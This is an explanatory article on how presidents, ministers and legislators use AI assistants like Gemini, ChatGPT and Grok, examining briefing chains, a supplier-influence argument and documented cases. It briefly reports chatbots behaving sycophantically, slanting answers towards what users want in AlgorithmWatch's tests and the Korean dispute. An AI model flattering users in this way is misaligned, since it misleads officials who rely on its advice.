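# AI assistants as advisers and information filters for senior officials

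## How advice reaches a decision-maker, and where an AI assistant enters

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers written requests in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Gemini from Google, Claude from Anthropic and Copilot from Microsoft. Each runs on a large language model, a system that developers train on large amounts of text until it can write fluently. Presidents, ministers, legislators and civil servants now use these tools to look things up, shorten documents and draft papers, and some governments have bought them for whole departments. In October 2026, their use caused a public dispute in South Korea. President Lee Jae Myung posted an answer from Gemini to defend his decision to bring the heads of two investigative agencies into Cabinet meetings. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that opposition politicians then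 put their own questions to Gemini and published answers unfavorable to the decision.

Leaders can base their decisions only on the information that reaches them. As more of them use AI assistants, it therefore matters whether the assistants are accurate, and also whether the few companies that make the models, or anyone able to tamper with them, could come to influence many decision-makers at once.

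### The briefing chain

Leaders rarely read raw material. An analyst reads the reports and statistics, a drafter turns them into a note, a private office shortens the note and decides how urgent it is, and the minister or president reads a page. These people and documents form the briefing chain. Any step that involves choosing what to keep, drop, rank or reword is an information filter.

In Britain the main document is the submission, the formal written advice on which a minister decides. According to *Making decisions in government*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, a submission explains why the minister has to take a decision, sets out several options with their risks and benefits, and recommends what to do, usually with the evidence in an annex. It then goes to the minister's private office, which for a secretary of state has between five and 18 staff. They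 check the quality of the advice, summarise it and choose what the minister sees first in the red box, the daily case of papers. Many private secretaries also add their own view, according to the institute's *Ministers' private offices*. Special advisers, who are political appointees, comment too. In the institute's *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, one of them recalls 30 to 50 submissions a day, and another admits to having ended up guessing the minister's answer from what the minister had said about a similar paper three months before.

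Former ministers have complained that officials can use this process to steer decisions. David Davis, who ran the department for leaving the European Union, described receiving a five- or ten-page document under a two-page summary, a one-page summary and a handwritten note, and called the practice "information control". George Eustice, a former environment secretary, warned against submissions with three options, two of them senseless and one the officials' favourite. Timing can also steer a decision. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* describes drafts that circulate for months while officials argue in the margins, and that reach the minister only when it is too late to send them back.

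*The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024) describes the US president's staff secretary as the last point of substantive control before a paper enters the Oval Office. The staff secretary decides which memos go in and whose opinion counts as relevant. Those memos may need to be short, and Richard Nixon hated decision memos longer than a page. In The Cipher Brief's *What I Learned Writing for the President's Daily Brief*, a former contributor recalls that intelligence reports for the president were also often one page long. A 1970 memorandum to Henry Kissinger, discussed in the Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)*, mentions a widespread suspicion that Nixon never read the CIA's brief at all.

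An assistant is fairly compared with these people, who have their own biases, rather than with an ideal of complete and impartial advice. But people in the human chain can also test one another's proposals. Jerry Jones, staff secretary under Nixon and Gerald Ford, told interviewers that his job was to kill ideas. He sent each proposal to its "natural enemies", so a Treasury idea went to Commerce, and an idea from the president's domestic policy staff went to the budget office. If the enemy could not kill it, it was worth pursuing. The test works because the two offices have different goals and knowledge, and because the president can ask either of them what it left out.

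### Direct and indirect use

In direct use, the official personally puts a question to an assistant. The exchange bypasses the private office, the lawyers and the rival department, and usually nobody else sees how the official phrased the question. The attraction is that a minister given Eustice's three options can ask for a fourth at eleven at night, and knows that the reply came from a machine.

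With indirect use, the assistant's output reaches the official in a paper prepared by someone else. An aide may use the assistant when drafting. In November 2026 a newspaper published photographs that appeared to show an aide to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, working on a speech with ChatGPT; Downing Street replied that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft and that the suggestions were not used, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026). Staff much further down may also use an assistant to summarise the raw material. The British Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum cases and another to search country information. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a hostile investigation by a campaign group, reports that the department's own experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April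 and July 2026.

Indirect use leaves the rest of the chain in place, but the people further along may not know there is anything unusual to check. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* relays a case that CNN uncovered, in which an American military analyst used a chatbot to work out what a Chinese ship was carrying. The analyst then used AI again to format the wrong answer as a standard intelligence report, and readers believed it was one.

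*Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, by AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Germany and Switzerland, points to a further difficulty. If many officials ask chatbots similar questions, their agreement can look like consensus when it only reflects the similarity of the answers. This would especially weaken Jones's test, because two departments that ask the same model to assess the same proposal are less effective opponents than they appear.

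### How an assistant forms an answer

Developers usually train a model in three stages, described for policymakers in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026). In pre-training, the model processes a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, and learns to predict the next word. Fine-tuning on smaller collections then improves its style, its knowledge of particular fields or its ability to follow instructions. In the last stage, alignment, developers adjust the model towards human preferences and safety requirements. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer changes the model to make the preferred kind more likely. These people's preferences, and the developer's instructions about what to prefer, then influence every answer the model gives.

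The finished model produces text one token at a time, a token being a common word or a fragment of one. It takes in all the text so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If x stands for everything in front of the model at the start, the probability of a whole answer made of tokens t₁ to tₙ is

P(answer | x) = P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

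The official who types a question writes only part of the model's input. The rest can include the system prompt, standing instructions from the assistant's operator that users normally never see. It can also include earlier turns of the conversation and passages that the software has retrieved from the web or a department's files because they seemed relevant. The model's answer is not checked against the world unless someone has added a separate step for that. Fourie and colleagues compare a model to a calculator that returns a plausible continuation instead of a correct number. A false continuation that the model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

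The same question can get different answers for several unrelated reasons. One is chance. Suppose that after the words "the evidence favours" a model gives a probability of 55% to "stricter" and 45% to "lighter". Two officials who send identical requests will then get opposite words about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). Because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the rest of each answer will tend to support the word already chosen. Operators can reduce this randomness, but many leave some in. Answers can also differ because the supplier has replaced the model or changed the system prompt between requests, or because the retrieved documents differ.

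The wording around a question can also affect the answer, and AlgorithmWatch ran small tests of this with prompts like those an official might write. In one, a policy analyst asked for replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and the other from the office of a centre-right one. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supported. The first reply favoured strong regulation and the second favoured caution about it, each with "medium" confidence. The emails also expressed opposite worries, and the prompt asked for replies that were as helpful as possible to each recipient. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are answering, is therefore a more likely explanation than the change of addressee, to which AlgorithmWatch attributes the difference. A better-controlled test changed only the supposed source of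 an argument for nuclear power. The argument scored 0.78 out of 1 when attributed to a university institute and 0.58 when attributed to a foundation known for opposing nuclear power. Many people would instead find the argument more convincing from a former opponent. Such reversals in the answers did not appear every time, and AlgorithmWatch does not claim to have measured how common they are.

In the Korean dispute, an opposition lawmaker accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question", though the same could be true of the answers on her own side.

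### The concentrated-channel argument

The worry about power is that assistants could become a concentrated channel, a route by which whoever controls or influences a few AI systems could affect many decision-makers at once. Spelled out, it depends on five conditions:

1. Officials rely on assistants, either directly or through papers that others have prepared with them.
2. A few systems serve most of these officials.
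3. The outputs change what officials believe or decide.
4. Somebody is able to influence the outputs.
5. Existing checks would miss that influence.

The full worry requires all five conditions to hold. If officials used dozens of unrelated systems, anyone who wanted to steer them would have to reach each system separately. If the outputs didn't change officials' judgements, controlling those outputs would achieve little, and an official who quotes an AI has not necessarily been influenced by it. Lee's office insists that he was only checking facts about the law, and Lee said that he already had the answer. If that is right, he got supporting material from Gemini rather than advice. And if a private secretary or a rival department reliably caught slanted advice, the influence would stop there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of civilizational risk, similarly requires any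 argument from concentrated power to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

Equal access to the tools would not remove the problem. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) argues that when both sides of a contest can use the most capable persuasive systems, power may flow to the suppliers instead of the users. The argument concerns persuasion in general and applies to advice only by analogy, but the analogy seems fair. If a government and its opposition consult the same assistant, neither gains an advantage over the other, but the company that supplies it could influence both.

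The conditions also affect one another. Fourie and colleagues warn that policymakers who hand over their analysis and drafting may lose the skill to do either, and that tools switched on by default, under terms that can change without notice, leave them dependent on systems they do not control. Heavier reliance would then weaken the checks meant to catch bad answers.

A mistaken output can do harm even when nobody intends to mislead. It does so whenever an official relies on it, it changes a judgement and nobody catches the error in time. The number of officials using the same system affects only how far the mistake spreads. According to CNN's account, nobody meant to mislead anyone about the Chinese ship, but armed personnel were preparing to board it before somebody looked more closely.

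Keeping assistants away from officials may also be risky. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the concern that procurement rules, data privacy worries and unfamiliarity will stop decision-makers from using good AI advice when they most need it. It adds that leaders might follow only the advice they already find appealing, in which case even an excellent assistant would change very little.

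### How good the evidence is

Most conversations between officials and assistants are private, so claims about them rest on evidence of very unequal quality.

Released chat logs are the best evidence of how officials use AI assistants. The magazine New Scientist obtained ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, through a freedom of information request, which obliges a public body to hand over records unless an exemption applies. AlgorithmWatch reports that there were seven prompts, including one asking which podcasts he should appear on and another asking why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. A log shows what an official asked, but not how the answer affected a decision. It may also be a small sample, because the British government rejected later requests for broader lists as "vexatious".

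An official's own statement about using AI is weaker evidence than a log, because officials have reasons to exaggerate their use, such as wanting to look modern, and reasons to understate it. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent one or two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch asked for his prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his function as minister. The ministry may regard the use he described as private.

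CNN had four anonymous sources for the claim that the American military moved towards intercepting the ship. That is much better than one source, but readers cannot judge what the four knew or wanted. CNN also could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool.

The weakest evidence is inference from a text's style or contents. When the Trump administration announced its tariffs in April 2025, observers worked out a formula that reproduced many of the numbers, and found that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to fix a trade deficit. AlgorithmWatch treats this as an example of chatbot influence but concedes that nobody can prove it. A matching formula is more specific evidence than suspiciously smooth prose, but models learn from human writing, and an economist in a hurry could have arrived at the same crude calculation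 without a chatbot.

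## Heads of government and ministers who consult chatbots

### Leaders who describe their own use

In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he often used ChatGPT and Le Chat, an assistant made by the French company Mistral. He said he used them for a second opinion, asking questions such as what others had done and whether "we" should think the complete opposite. He named no decision that an answer had changed and published none of the exchanges, so outsiders do not know what answers he received.

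The remark drew a lot of criticism. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, warned against typing sensitive information into chatbots. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, argued that a chatbot can't give a meaningful opinion on political ideas because its answers reflect the views of the people who built it. She also thought relying on one for simple things would lead to overconfidence. "We didn't vote for ChatGPT," she told the newspaper Dagens Nyheter. The tabloid Aftonbladet complained in an editorial that chatbots tend to write what their users want to hear.

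Kristersson's spokesman replied that nothing security-sensitive went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them only to get a rough idea. His use of them can be defended on other grounds too. Asking for a second opinion implies that he already had a first, and he had not said that he'd stopped listening to his officials. Dignum's remark about voting would also rule out the friends, economists and columnists whom prime ministers consult, since nobody elected them either. Asking for the opposite case is also a good habit. Jerry Jones wanted much the same thing in the Nixon White House when he sent proposals to the departments most likely to hate them.

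Aftonbladet's complaint is harder to answer. A rival department objects because it has something to lose, and it keeps objecting after the president has made his preference clear. A chatbot argues the opposite case only when the user asks, and the wording of the request may limit how forcefully it argues. Nobody else has seen Kristersson's exchanges, so outsiders can't tell whether he got real opposition or only a mild version of it.

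Emmanuel Macron has said even less about what he asks. In an interview on the television channel France 2 in June 2026, the French president said that of course he used AI, for all sorts of things. *Moi, j'utilise bien sûr l'intelligence artificielle* (Rakt, 2026) reports that these included research and learning, and that he said he never delegates to the AI. He gave no example of a question or an answer, but he did say that he uses only Mistral's assistant. He urged everyone else to use it too, arguing that use helps to train and improve it.

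Macron had given a reason for caring about the brand seven months earlier. He predicted that more and more French people would ask a chatbot whom to vote for, and he doubted that the interests behind ChatGPT were neutral or fully aligned with those of France, according to CNews' *«Pour qui dois-je voter, ChatGPT ?»* (2025). Choosing a French supplier does more about alignment with France than about neutrality, because Mistral also has interests, presumably including how the French state regulates and buys AI. Macron's explanation of how the assistant improves also raises Fischer-Hübner's question again, because if the company learns from its users' conversations, a president has to be careful about what he types, whatever the company's nationality.

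### Peter Kyle's prompts and his successors' answer

The British case is better documented, because New Scientist obtained actual prompts. Kyle, then technology secretary, asked ChatGPT to explain "quantum", "antimatter" and "digital inclusion". He also asked which podcasts would suit his responsibilities and let him reach a wide audience, and ChatGPT suggested two science programmes, The Infinite Monkey Cage and The Naked Scientists.

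Only Kyle's question about small businesses came close to policy. He asked why they had been slow to adopt AI, a problem his own department was working on. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) quotes from the ten-point list he received. According to the list, many firms did not know about the government's existing programmes or found them hard to navigate, limited funding put others off, and complying with data protection law could be "a significant hurdle".

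These points are reasonable, and an official might well have offered the same ones. But the passages that Villegas quotes contain no figures and would not help a minister rank the barriers. The ranking matters because a minister who thinks that firms are short of money will turn to subsidies, while one who thinks that data protection law is the obstacle may want to loosen it. No public evidence connects the list to anything Kyle did afterwards. A government spokesperson said that his use of the technology did not replace the comprehensive advice he routinely received from officials. Kyle had been open about using it. The year before, he had told The Times that ChatGPT was a good tutor and that he had asked it about quantum mechanics.

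His successor, Liz Kendall, became technology secretary in September 2025, and Kanishka Narayan became AI minister the same month. Tech.eu reports that the government, replying to a freedom of information request made in April 2026, said neither had used ChatGPT or another AI chatbot for ministerial business since taking office. Both use AI privately. Kendall told the BBC that she used it "personally rather than at work", and the Telegraph has reported that Narayan uses ChatGPT for "core research" and background information.

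The British answer is the government's own account of its ministers, and it depends heavily on how the government separates personal from ministerial use. An AI minister's background research could easily bear on AI policy, even when he does it at home on his own account. Karsten Wildberger's use of chatbots raised the same difficulty in Germany. Still, the British answer is useful evidence against the impression that every technology minister now consults a chatbot about policy.

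It also does not cover indirect use. The government's spokesperson said that the two ministers did not personally use chatbots for ministerial business, but that the government was "using a range of AI tools to support the work that they direct". One of these is Consult, a program that helps officials analyse responses to public consultations. The government says it sped up the analysis of more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector. A minister who has never opened ChatGPT may therefore still base decisions on material that a model has sorted.

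### "I asked Gemini"

Lee Jae Myung was known for using chatbots before his dispute with the opposition in October 2026. Before he took office, he said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*.

The argument was about whether the head of an investigative agency should attend Cabinet meetings. South Korea had stripped its prosecutors of their independent investigative powers, and as part of that overhaul the Serious Crime Investigation Agency began work on 2 October. Its first chief, Kim Ji-yong, attended a Cabinet meeting on 20 October, the day after receiving his letter of appointment. Critics objected that even officials in the president's office can come under investigation, and that seeing the president every week could put the investigators under political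 pressure. A civic group, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, also opposed the practice, as The Korea Times' *Inaugural SCIA chief attends Cabinet meeting amid political neutrality concerns* (2026) reports.

Lee replied the next day on X, under the heading "I asked Gemini". UDN's *李在明稱「我問過Gemini」作施政答辯 反對派：乾脆讓AI做總統* (2026) reproduces the Korean text of the post, which includes an answer but not the question. The answer cites article 66 of the constitution, which places executive power in a government headed by the president, and article 11 of the Government Organization Act, under which the president directs and supervises the heads of all central administrative agencies. It classes the investigation agency and the new Prosecution Service as central administrative agencies. It also cites provisions that allow the heads of important agencies to attend Cabinet meetings and speak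 about their work if the prime minister designates them. It concludes that the case against attendance is sophistry, and that the demand is unconstitutional and would turn the two agencies into a sanctuary beyond democratic control.

If the legal citations are right, they show that the law permits the chiefs to attend, but not that keeping them away would be unconstitutional. Someone can accept the president's authority over an agency and still think that he should exercise it at a distance. The tone is also odd for a check of legal facts. Words such as "sophistry" are more typical of an advocate. They would be less surprising if the question had asked for a rebuttal, but that is a guess without seeing the question.

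Opposition politicians then consulted the same chatbot. Na Kyung-won, a legislator in the People Power Party, accused Lee of asking a biased question and published an answer of her own. It warned that justifying the chiefs' attendance by the president's general power of supervision could damage their agencies' political neutrality and quasi-judicial character. It added that if a president used that power to pressure individual investigations, this could amount to abuse of authority or grounds for impeachment. OhmyNews' *이재명 AI 답변에 보수야권 "대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸자"* points out that the answer did not find attendance itself unlawful or impeachable. Na nevertheless demanded an end to the practice and called it grounds for impeachment. The next day she said on the radio that Gemini had told her so. Unless she had obtained a second, stronger answer by then, she had left out the condition about pressuring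 investigations.

Her colleague Kim Jae-won played Gemini's voice aloud at a meeting of the party's leadership on 22 October, and in his case both the questions and the answers are public. *野 최고위 등장한 제미나이 “나는 통치 행위 대신 못 해”* (박, 2026) gives the wording. Kim asked whether having the investigators sit in on Cabinet meetings wasn't quite likely to destroy public trust in their fairness, neutrality and independence. Gemini replied that attendance alone was enough to create the mistaken impression that their independence was shaken, and that it called for additional safeguards or particular caution. Kim then asked whether it would be better for Gemini to be president itself, if the president was going to govern by asking it. Gemini said that it fully understood the user's frustration, and that AI cannot govern or make responsible judgements in a leader's place.

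Kim's first question strongly implied the answer he wanted, but Gemini did not fully give it. Its reply mentioned a misleading impression and safeguards, but did not say that the investigators should stay away. Yoon Sang-hyun, another legislator in the party, told a parliamentary hearing about a blunter reply, which said that regular attendance was inappropriate. A third, Park Soo-young, claimed it was common knowledge that Gemini gives agreeable answers to users who press it, and accused Lee of pressing it, according to Segye Ilbo's *이준석 “대통령을 제미나이로 바꾸면 되지 않나” 한동훈 “제미나이 할아버지를 데려와도 안 돼”*. Park offered no evidence about Lee's conversation.

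The answers contradict each other less than they seem to, because they mainly address different questions. Lee's answer was mainly about whether the chiefs may lawfully attend, and his opponents' answers were mainly about whether attending is wise or looks proper. A lawyer could say yes to the first and express doubts about the second in the same memo, and a good submission would have given the president both. Each politician instead published the part that suited him or her, which appeared neutral because it came from a chatbot.

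Lee wrote on 22 October that he had quoted Gemini to let his critics feel how elementary their mistakes of logic and fact were, not because he didn't know the law. OhmyNews' *이 대통령 "중수청 지휘감독 포기는 탄핵사유이자 직무유기"* reports this explanation and a response from his press secretary, Sung Ki-hong. Sung said that describing the president as running the country by relying on AI distorts the facts, and that the attendance policy expressed Lee's own philosophy and will.

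The dates support Sung. Yi reports that since January, nine months before he posted Gemini's answer, Lee had been calling for the heads of investigative bodies to attend, so in this case the president used the chatbot's answer to support a decision he had already made. The contrary answers had no visible effect. Kim Ji-yong attended again on 27 October, although he had told parliament that he would consult the interior ministry about whether to continue, according to The Korea Times' *Investigation body chief attends Cabinet meeting for 2nd time amid controversy* (2026).

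The episode still raises concerns. Segye Ilbo's *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* objects that Gemini is a private service, not a body that gives the government official legal opinions, such as the Ministry of Government Legislation, and that a president who publishes its answer invites people to treat it as a kind of ruling. The newspaper adds that the presidential office restricts generative AI in its internal work for fear of leaks, and that Google tells users to check Gemini's answers themselves. Lee Ki-in, a politician in the smaller Reform Party, asked where the president's aides had gone, and whether only the president and a chat window were left. He was mocking the president, but it was a fair question about how the president is briefed. An official legal opinion has an author who must answer for it, and a private secretary might have asked what the other side would get from the same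 chatbot.

### Trump, Musk and Grok

The most consequential decision anyone has linked to a leader's chatbot use is the American capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, on 3 January 2026. The link comes from *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME magazine profile of Donald Trump. According to the profile, Elon Musk came to the Oval Office for an undisclosed meeting in December 2025, and Trump spent hours questioning Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. He asked about his presidency, his legacy, and how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a repressive and deeply unpopular dictator and answered that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate his fall.

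This account comes only from one unnamed official who was in the room. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026), a blog post that quotes the passage, notes that TIME printed no response about the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. A participant is a better source than someone who heard about the meeting later, but one person's memory after ten months is weak evidence for the exact wording of a question and answer. No transcript is public, though members of Congress have asked for the records. When reporters on Air Force One asked Trump about AI in the autumn of 2026, he said, "I use AI. Yes, I do," but declined to tell them how, according to The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*.

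Other outlets soon took the story further than TIME had, including Euronews in *Did Trump order Maduro's kidnapping based on Grok's advice?* (2026). No evidence shows that Grok determined the operation, and Știrile ProTV's *Dezvăluire Time* observes that nothing in the published account shows the chatbot recommending it. The timing also suggests that Grok was not the cause. Trump had confirmed on 15 October 2025 that he had authorised covert CIA operations in Venezuela, American forces were already striking boats that his administration linked to drug trafficking, and he had talked of extending the strikes to targets on land. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Capture de Maduro* (2026) sets out this sequence, and adds that Trump refused to say in October whether the covert operations were meant to remove Maduro. Trump was probably already considering a capture when he asked how people would react to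 one.

A smaller influence is harder to rule out. Someone who is leaning towards an operation but worried about how the population will react may find it easier to go ahead after hearing that people will celebrate. Nobody outside the White House knows whether Trump was worried about this, or whether the intelligence agencies had already given him the same forecast.

Venezuelans did celebrate in the streets, and TIME reports that Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious", according to officials. But the forecast was easy, because Maduro was known to be unpopular, and the celebrations are weak evidence about whether removing him was wise. If a success like this leads a president to trust Grok on harder questions, that would be a higher-stakes case of the overconfidence Dignum worried about in Sweden.

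This case differs from the others because Musk, who controls Grok's maker, xAI, was in the room when Trump questioned the chatbot about Venezuela. As far as anyone knows, the makers of the products Kristersson and Kyle used did not know what the two men were asking. TIME describes Trump at the time as "increasingly in thrall to the tech executives courting him". There is no sign that anyone had tampered with Grok's answer. But xAI can alter how Grok behaves, and had done so more than once in 2025, so the case clearly meets the fourth condition of the concentrated-channel argument, that somebody is able to influence the outputs.

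### Words for speeches

Speeches offer a different kind of evidence of chatbot use, because they are public even when the chatbot conversations are not. On 13 November 2026, a train passenger photographed an aide to Andy Burnham consulting a chatbot before Burnham spoke to Welsh Labour in Cardiff. The Mail on Sunday, which published the photographs, said the aide wanted ideas for making the speech more emotive. Downing Street said the aide sought feedback on a finished draft and that none of it was used. A spokesperson added that Burnham writes most of his own speeches but, according to EconoTimes, did not identify who wrote this one.

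The two versions are compatible, since a request to make a finished draft more moving is a request for comments. ChatGPT's suggestions are not public, so nobody can compare them with what Burnham said. Even by the newspaper's account, the aide was asking about style, and warmer wording would not have changed a policy. Staff have long tried to make leaders' speeches more moving.

In a major speech in the summer of 2025, Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, attributed a quotation to Elina Pahnke, a journalist in Malmö. An AI tool had made the quotation up, and Busch apologised in August. The OECD's *Swedish Deputy PM Uses AI-Fabricated Quote in Speech, Issues Public Apology* (2025) identifies the tool as ChatGPT. This is less certain than the fabrication itself, because the OECD summary is AI-generated and the Swedish headlines listed on its page mention only AI.

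A senior figure at Aftonbladet demanded that Busch's party, the Christian Democrats, publish the prompt, which could have helped show how the error arose. Somebody may have asked for a genuine quotation and received an invented one, which would be an ordinary hallucination. Or they may have asked for a line typical of Pahnke's views and then lost track of where it came from, which would put the drafting more at fault. Either way, any checks on the speech failed to catch a false statement about a living person, although a phone call to Pahnke would have settled the matter. This is the only one of these cases in which a chatbot's output demonstrably changed what a senior official did in public, but the change was to a speech, and no evidence links it to a government decision.

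### Systems with official titles

Two governments have gone further in their publicity and given an AI system a post. These announcements belong in a separate category because they show how a government wanted the public to see the system but provide little evidence of whom its leaders listen to.

In March 2023, Romania's prime minister, Nicolae Ciucă, presented Ion as his new honorary adviser and the first AI adviser to any government. Ion had a mirror-like casing and greeted Ciucă aloud at the launch. It was meant to collect what Romanians wrote on social media and the project's website, sort the messages by subject and report the public's concerns to the government. This would make it an information filter, closer to an opinion pollster or a press office than to an adviser who recommends a course of action. Such a filter can matter a good deal, because the people who post about politics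 online are not a representative sample of the country. But Ciucă left office in June 2023, and none of his decisions is known to have been shaped by Ion's reports.

Albania's Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website, where it helped people find and obtain official documents. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella would join his cabinet as the minister responsible for public procurement, and promised tenders entirely free of corruption. Diella then addressed parliament by video as an animated figure in traditional dress. The opposition protested and called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician was still accountable for it.

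When it was appointed, Diella had done only clerical work. The government credited it with helping to issue about 36,600 digital documents. Diella had not awarded contracts, and Rama said it would take over procurement decisions step by step. The government did not explain what human oversight there would be or how it would prevent manipulation of the system. If Diella does choose between bidders, those questions will be more pressing than any about Kristersson's second opinions, because it will be making decisions instead of advising the person who makes them.

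### How common the practice is

Nobody has counted how many leaders consult chatbots. The known cases came to light because a politician volunteered the information, a magazine filed a request, an official talked to a reporter, a train passenger took photographs or a quotation turned out to be false. These cases are not a fair sample. Technology ministers are overrepresented, since journalists think of asking them and they have a professional reason to look modern. Leaders who use chatbots discreetly and without obvious mistakes are missing.

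The closest thing to a systematic check comes from Britain, and it covers only three ministers, all of whom held technology posts. Kyle used ChatGPT for his work, and the government said Kendall and Narayan did not. Three technology ministers are too few to show what share of all ministers use chatbots. The answers also don't show whether Kendall and Narayan are more cautious than Kyle or were reacting to his embarrassment.

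Embarrassment may increasingly distort the record of leaders' chatbot use. Opposition politicians told Lee that he might as well hand his job to Gemini, and Kristersson's casual remark to a business newspaper led to a week of unflattering headlines. A prudent leader would keep quiet after seeing this, so disclosures could become rarer even as use grows.

The cases show that even national leaders use AI. Kristersson, Macron, Lee and Trump have all said publicly that they do, and the first three named the assistant. Across these cases and Wildberger's, leaders and ministers mention assistants from OpenAI, Google, Mistral, xAI and Anthropic. Five suppliers is a small number for so many governments, but Macron's example suggests that national loyalty may lead some leaders to choose a different assistant from the rest.

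The cases offer almost no evidence on whether chatbots' answers change decisions, and they would probably look much the same if they did. To detect an effect, an outsider would need to know what a leader thought beforehand, what the chatbot answered and what the leader then decided. Lee's dispute comes closest, because his policy was on record months before he posted the answer. Outsiders have no access to Kristersson's cabinet discussions, Kyle's thinking about small businesses or Trump's state of mind in December 2025.

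## Legislators and their staff

Legislators handle much of the same paperwork as ministers with much less support, often only a few aides. They vote on subjects they have never studied, answer hundreds of letters and speak in debates at short notice. Chatbots suit this kind of work, and some parliaments now supply them.

### Letters, amendments and questions

The Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (December 2023) lists how the US House of Representatives was already using AI. Staff were using it to draft memos, briefings, talking points and replies to constituents, summarise long documents, and tidy up the text of bills.

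The uses have since multiplied. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and aides. One Republican aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot. Another uses Claude to manage his office's budget for mail and advertisements to constituents. Mike Flood, a Republican congressman working on a housing bill that later passed, asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying up family homes. The interviews don't establish how common each use is, and reliable survey figures for members and staff are lacking.

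The same Republican aide's subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. Suggesting witnesses makes the assistant an information filter, because members at a hearing learn only from the people invited. If a model tends to suggest the experts who appear most often in its training text, less prominent ones may be overlooked. Nobody outside the subcommittee knows which names it suggested or whether the staff invited those people.

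Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama comes closer to taking advice. On long drives across his state he talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for older people and for people on low incomes. He told The Washington Post that it was like talking to an expert. "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct," he said, but he thought they put you on the right path. Someone still learning a subject can't easily judge whether they do, and a driver can't look anything up. But he would probably be listening to the radio otherwise, and a general explanation of Medicaid is a fairly easy request. Tuberville didn't mention any vote or opinion that ChatGPT had changed.

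In Britain much of the argument concerns casework, the help MPs give constituents with individual problems. Mike Reader, a Labour MP who receives more than 500 emails a week, uses ChatGPT to refine his replies. Charlotte Nichols, also Labour, won't use it for casework because she worries about where sensitive information would go. She also doubts it saves time if staff have to check everything it produces, as she explained in PoliticsHome's *MPs Are Divided Over Whether They Should Use AI*. Parliament has run a trial of the paid version of Copilot, according to Hansard's *Technology* (2025).

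Assistants may also be creating work for government departments, which have to answer written questions from MPs and peers. Sky News counted 90,331 of these questions in 2025, up from 49,125 in 2024, and reported that some MPs submitted 10 or 20 times as many in the second half of 2025 as in the same months of 2024. The Spectator's *Parliament's artificial scrutiny* (2026) reported that Commons clerks blamed AI. A podcast from the Hansard Society, a research charity that studies Parliament, raised the possibility that ambitious new MPs were responsible. The comparison with late 2024 is a little unfair, because many members were just starting after a general election. AI is a plausible cause of some of the increase, but the totals can't show how much.

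### How Congress came to allow chatbots

In June 2023 the House banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed limited use of the paid one, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Staff could use the paid version for "research and evaluation" but not in their ordinary work. By December more than 200 staffers from over 120 offices had taken part in an advisory group on AI. The chief administrative officer, who manages the chamber's technology, ran the group and at first also paid for ChatGPT subscriptions. In February 2024 her office stopped paying, and members' offices that wanted the tool had to buy it themselves. They also no longer had to report their use to her, which removed one of the House's few ways of knowing what staff did with a chatbot. The Committee on House Administration records that her office hoped ending the reporting requirement would increase use.

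A month later the same officer, Catherine Szpindor, had the commercial version of Copilot removed from the House's Windows devices and blocked. She did this because it risked leaking House data to cloud services the chamber had not approved, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Gets Path to Return Copilot to US House Staffers* (2024). Staff could still use paid ChatGPT. The ban therefore had little to do with the quality of Copilot's answers. Within a week Szpindor announced she would review a more secure version for government customers.

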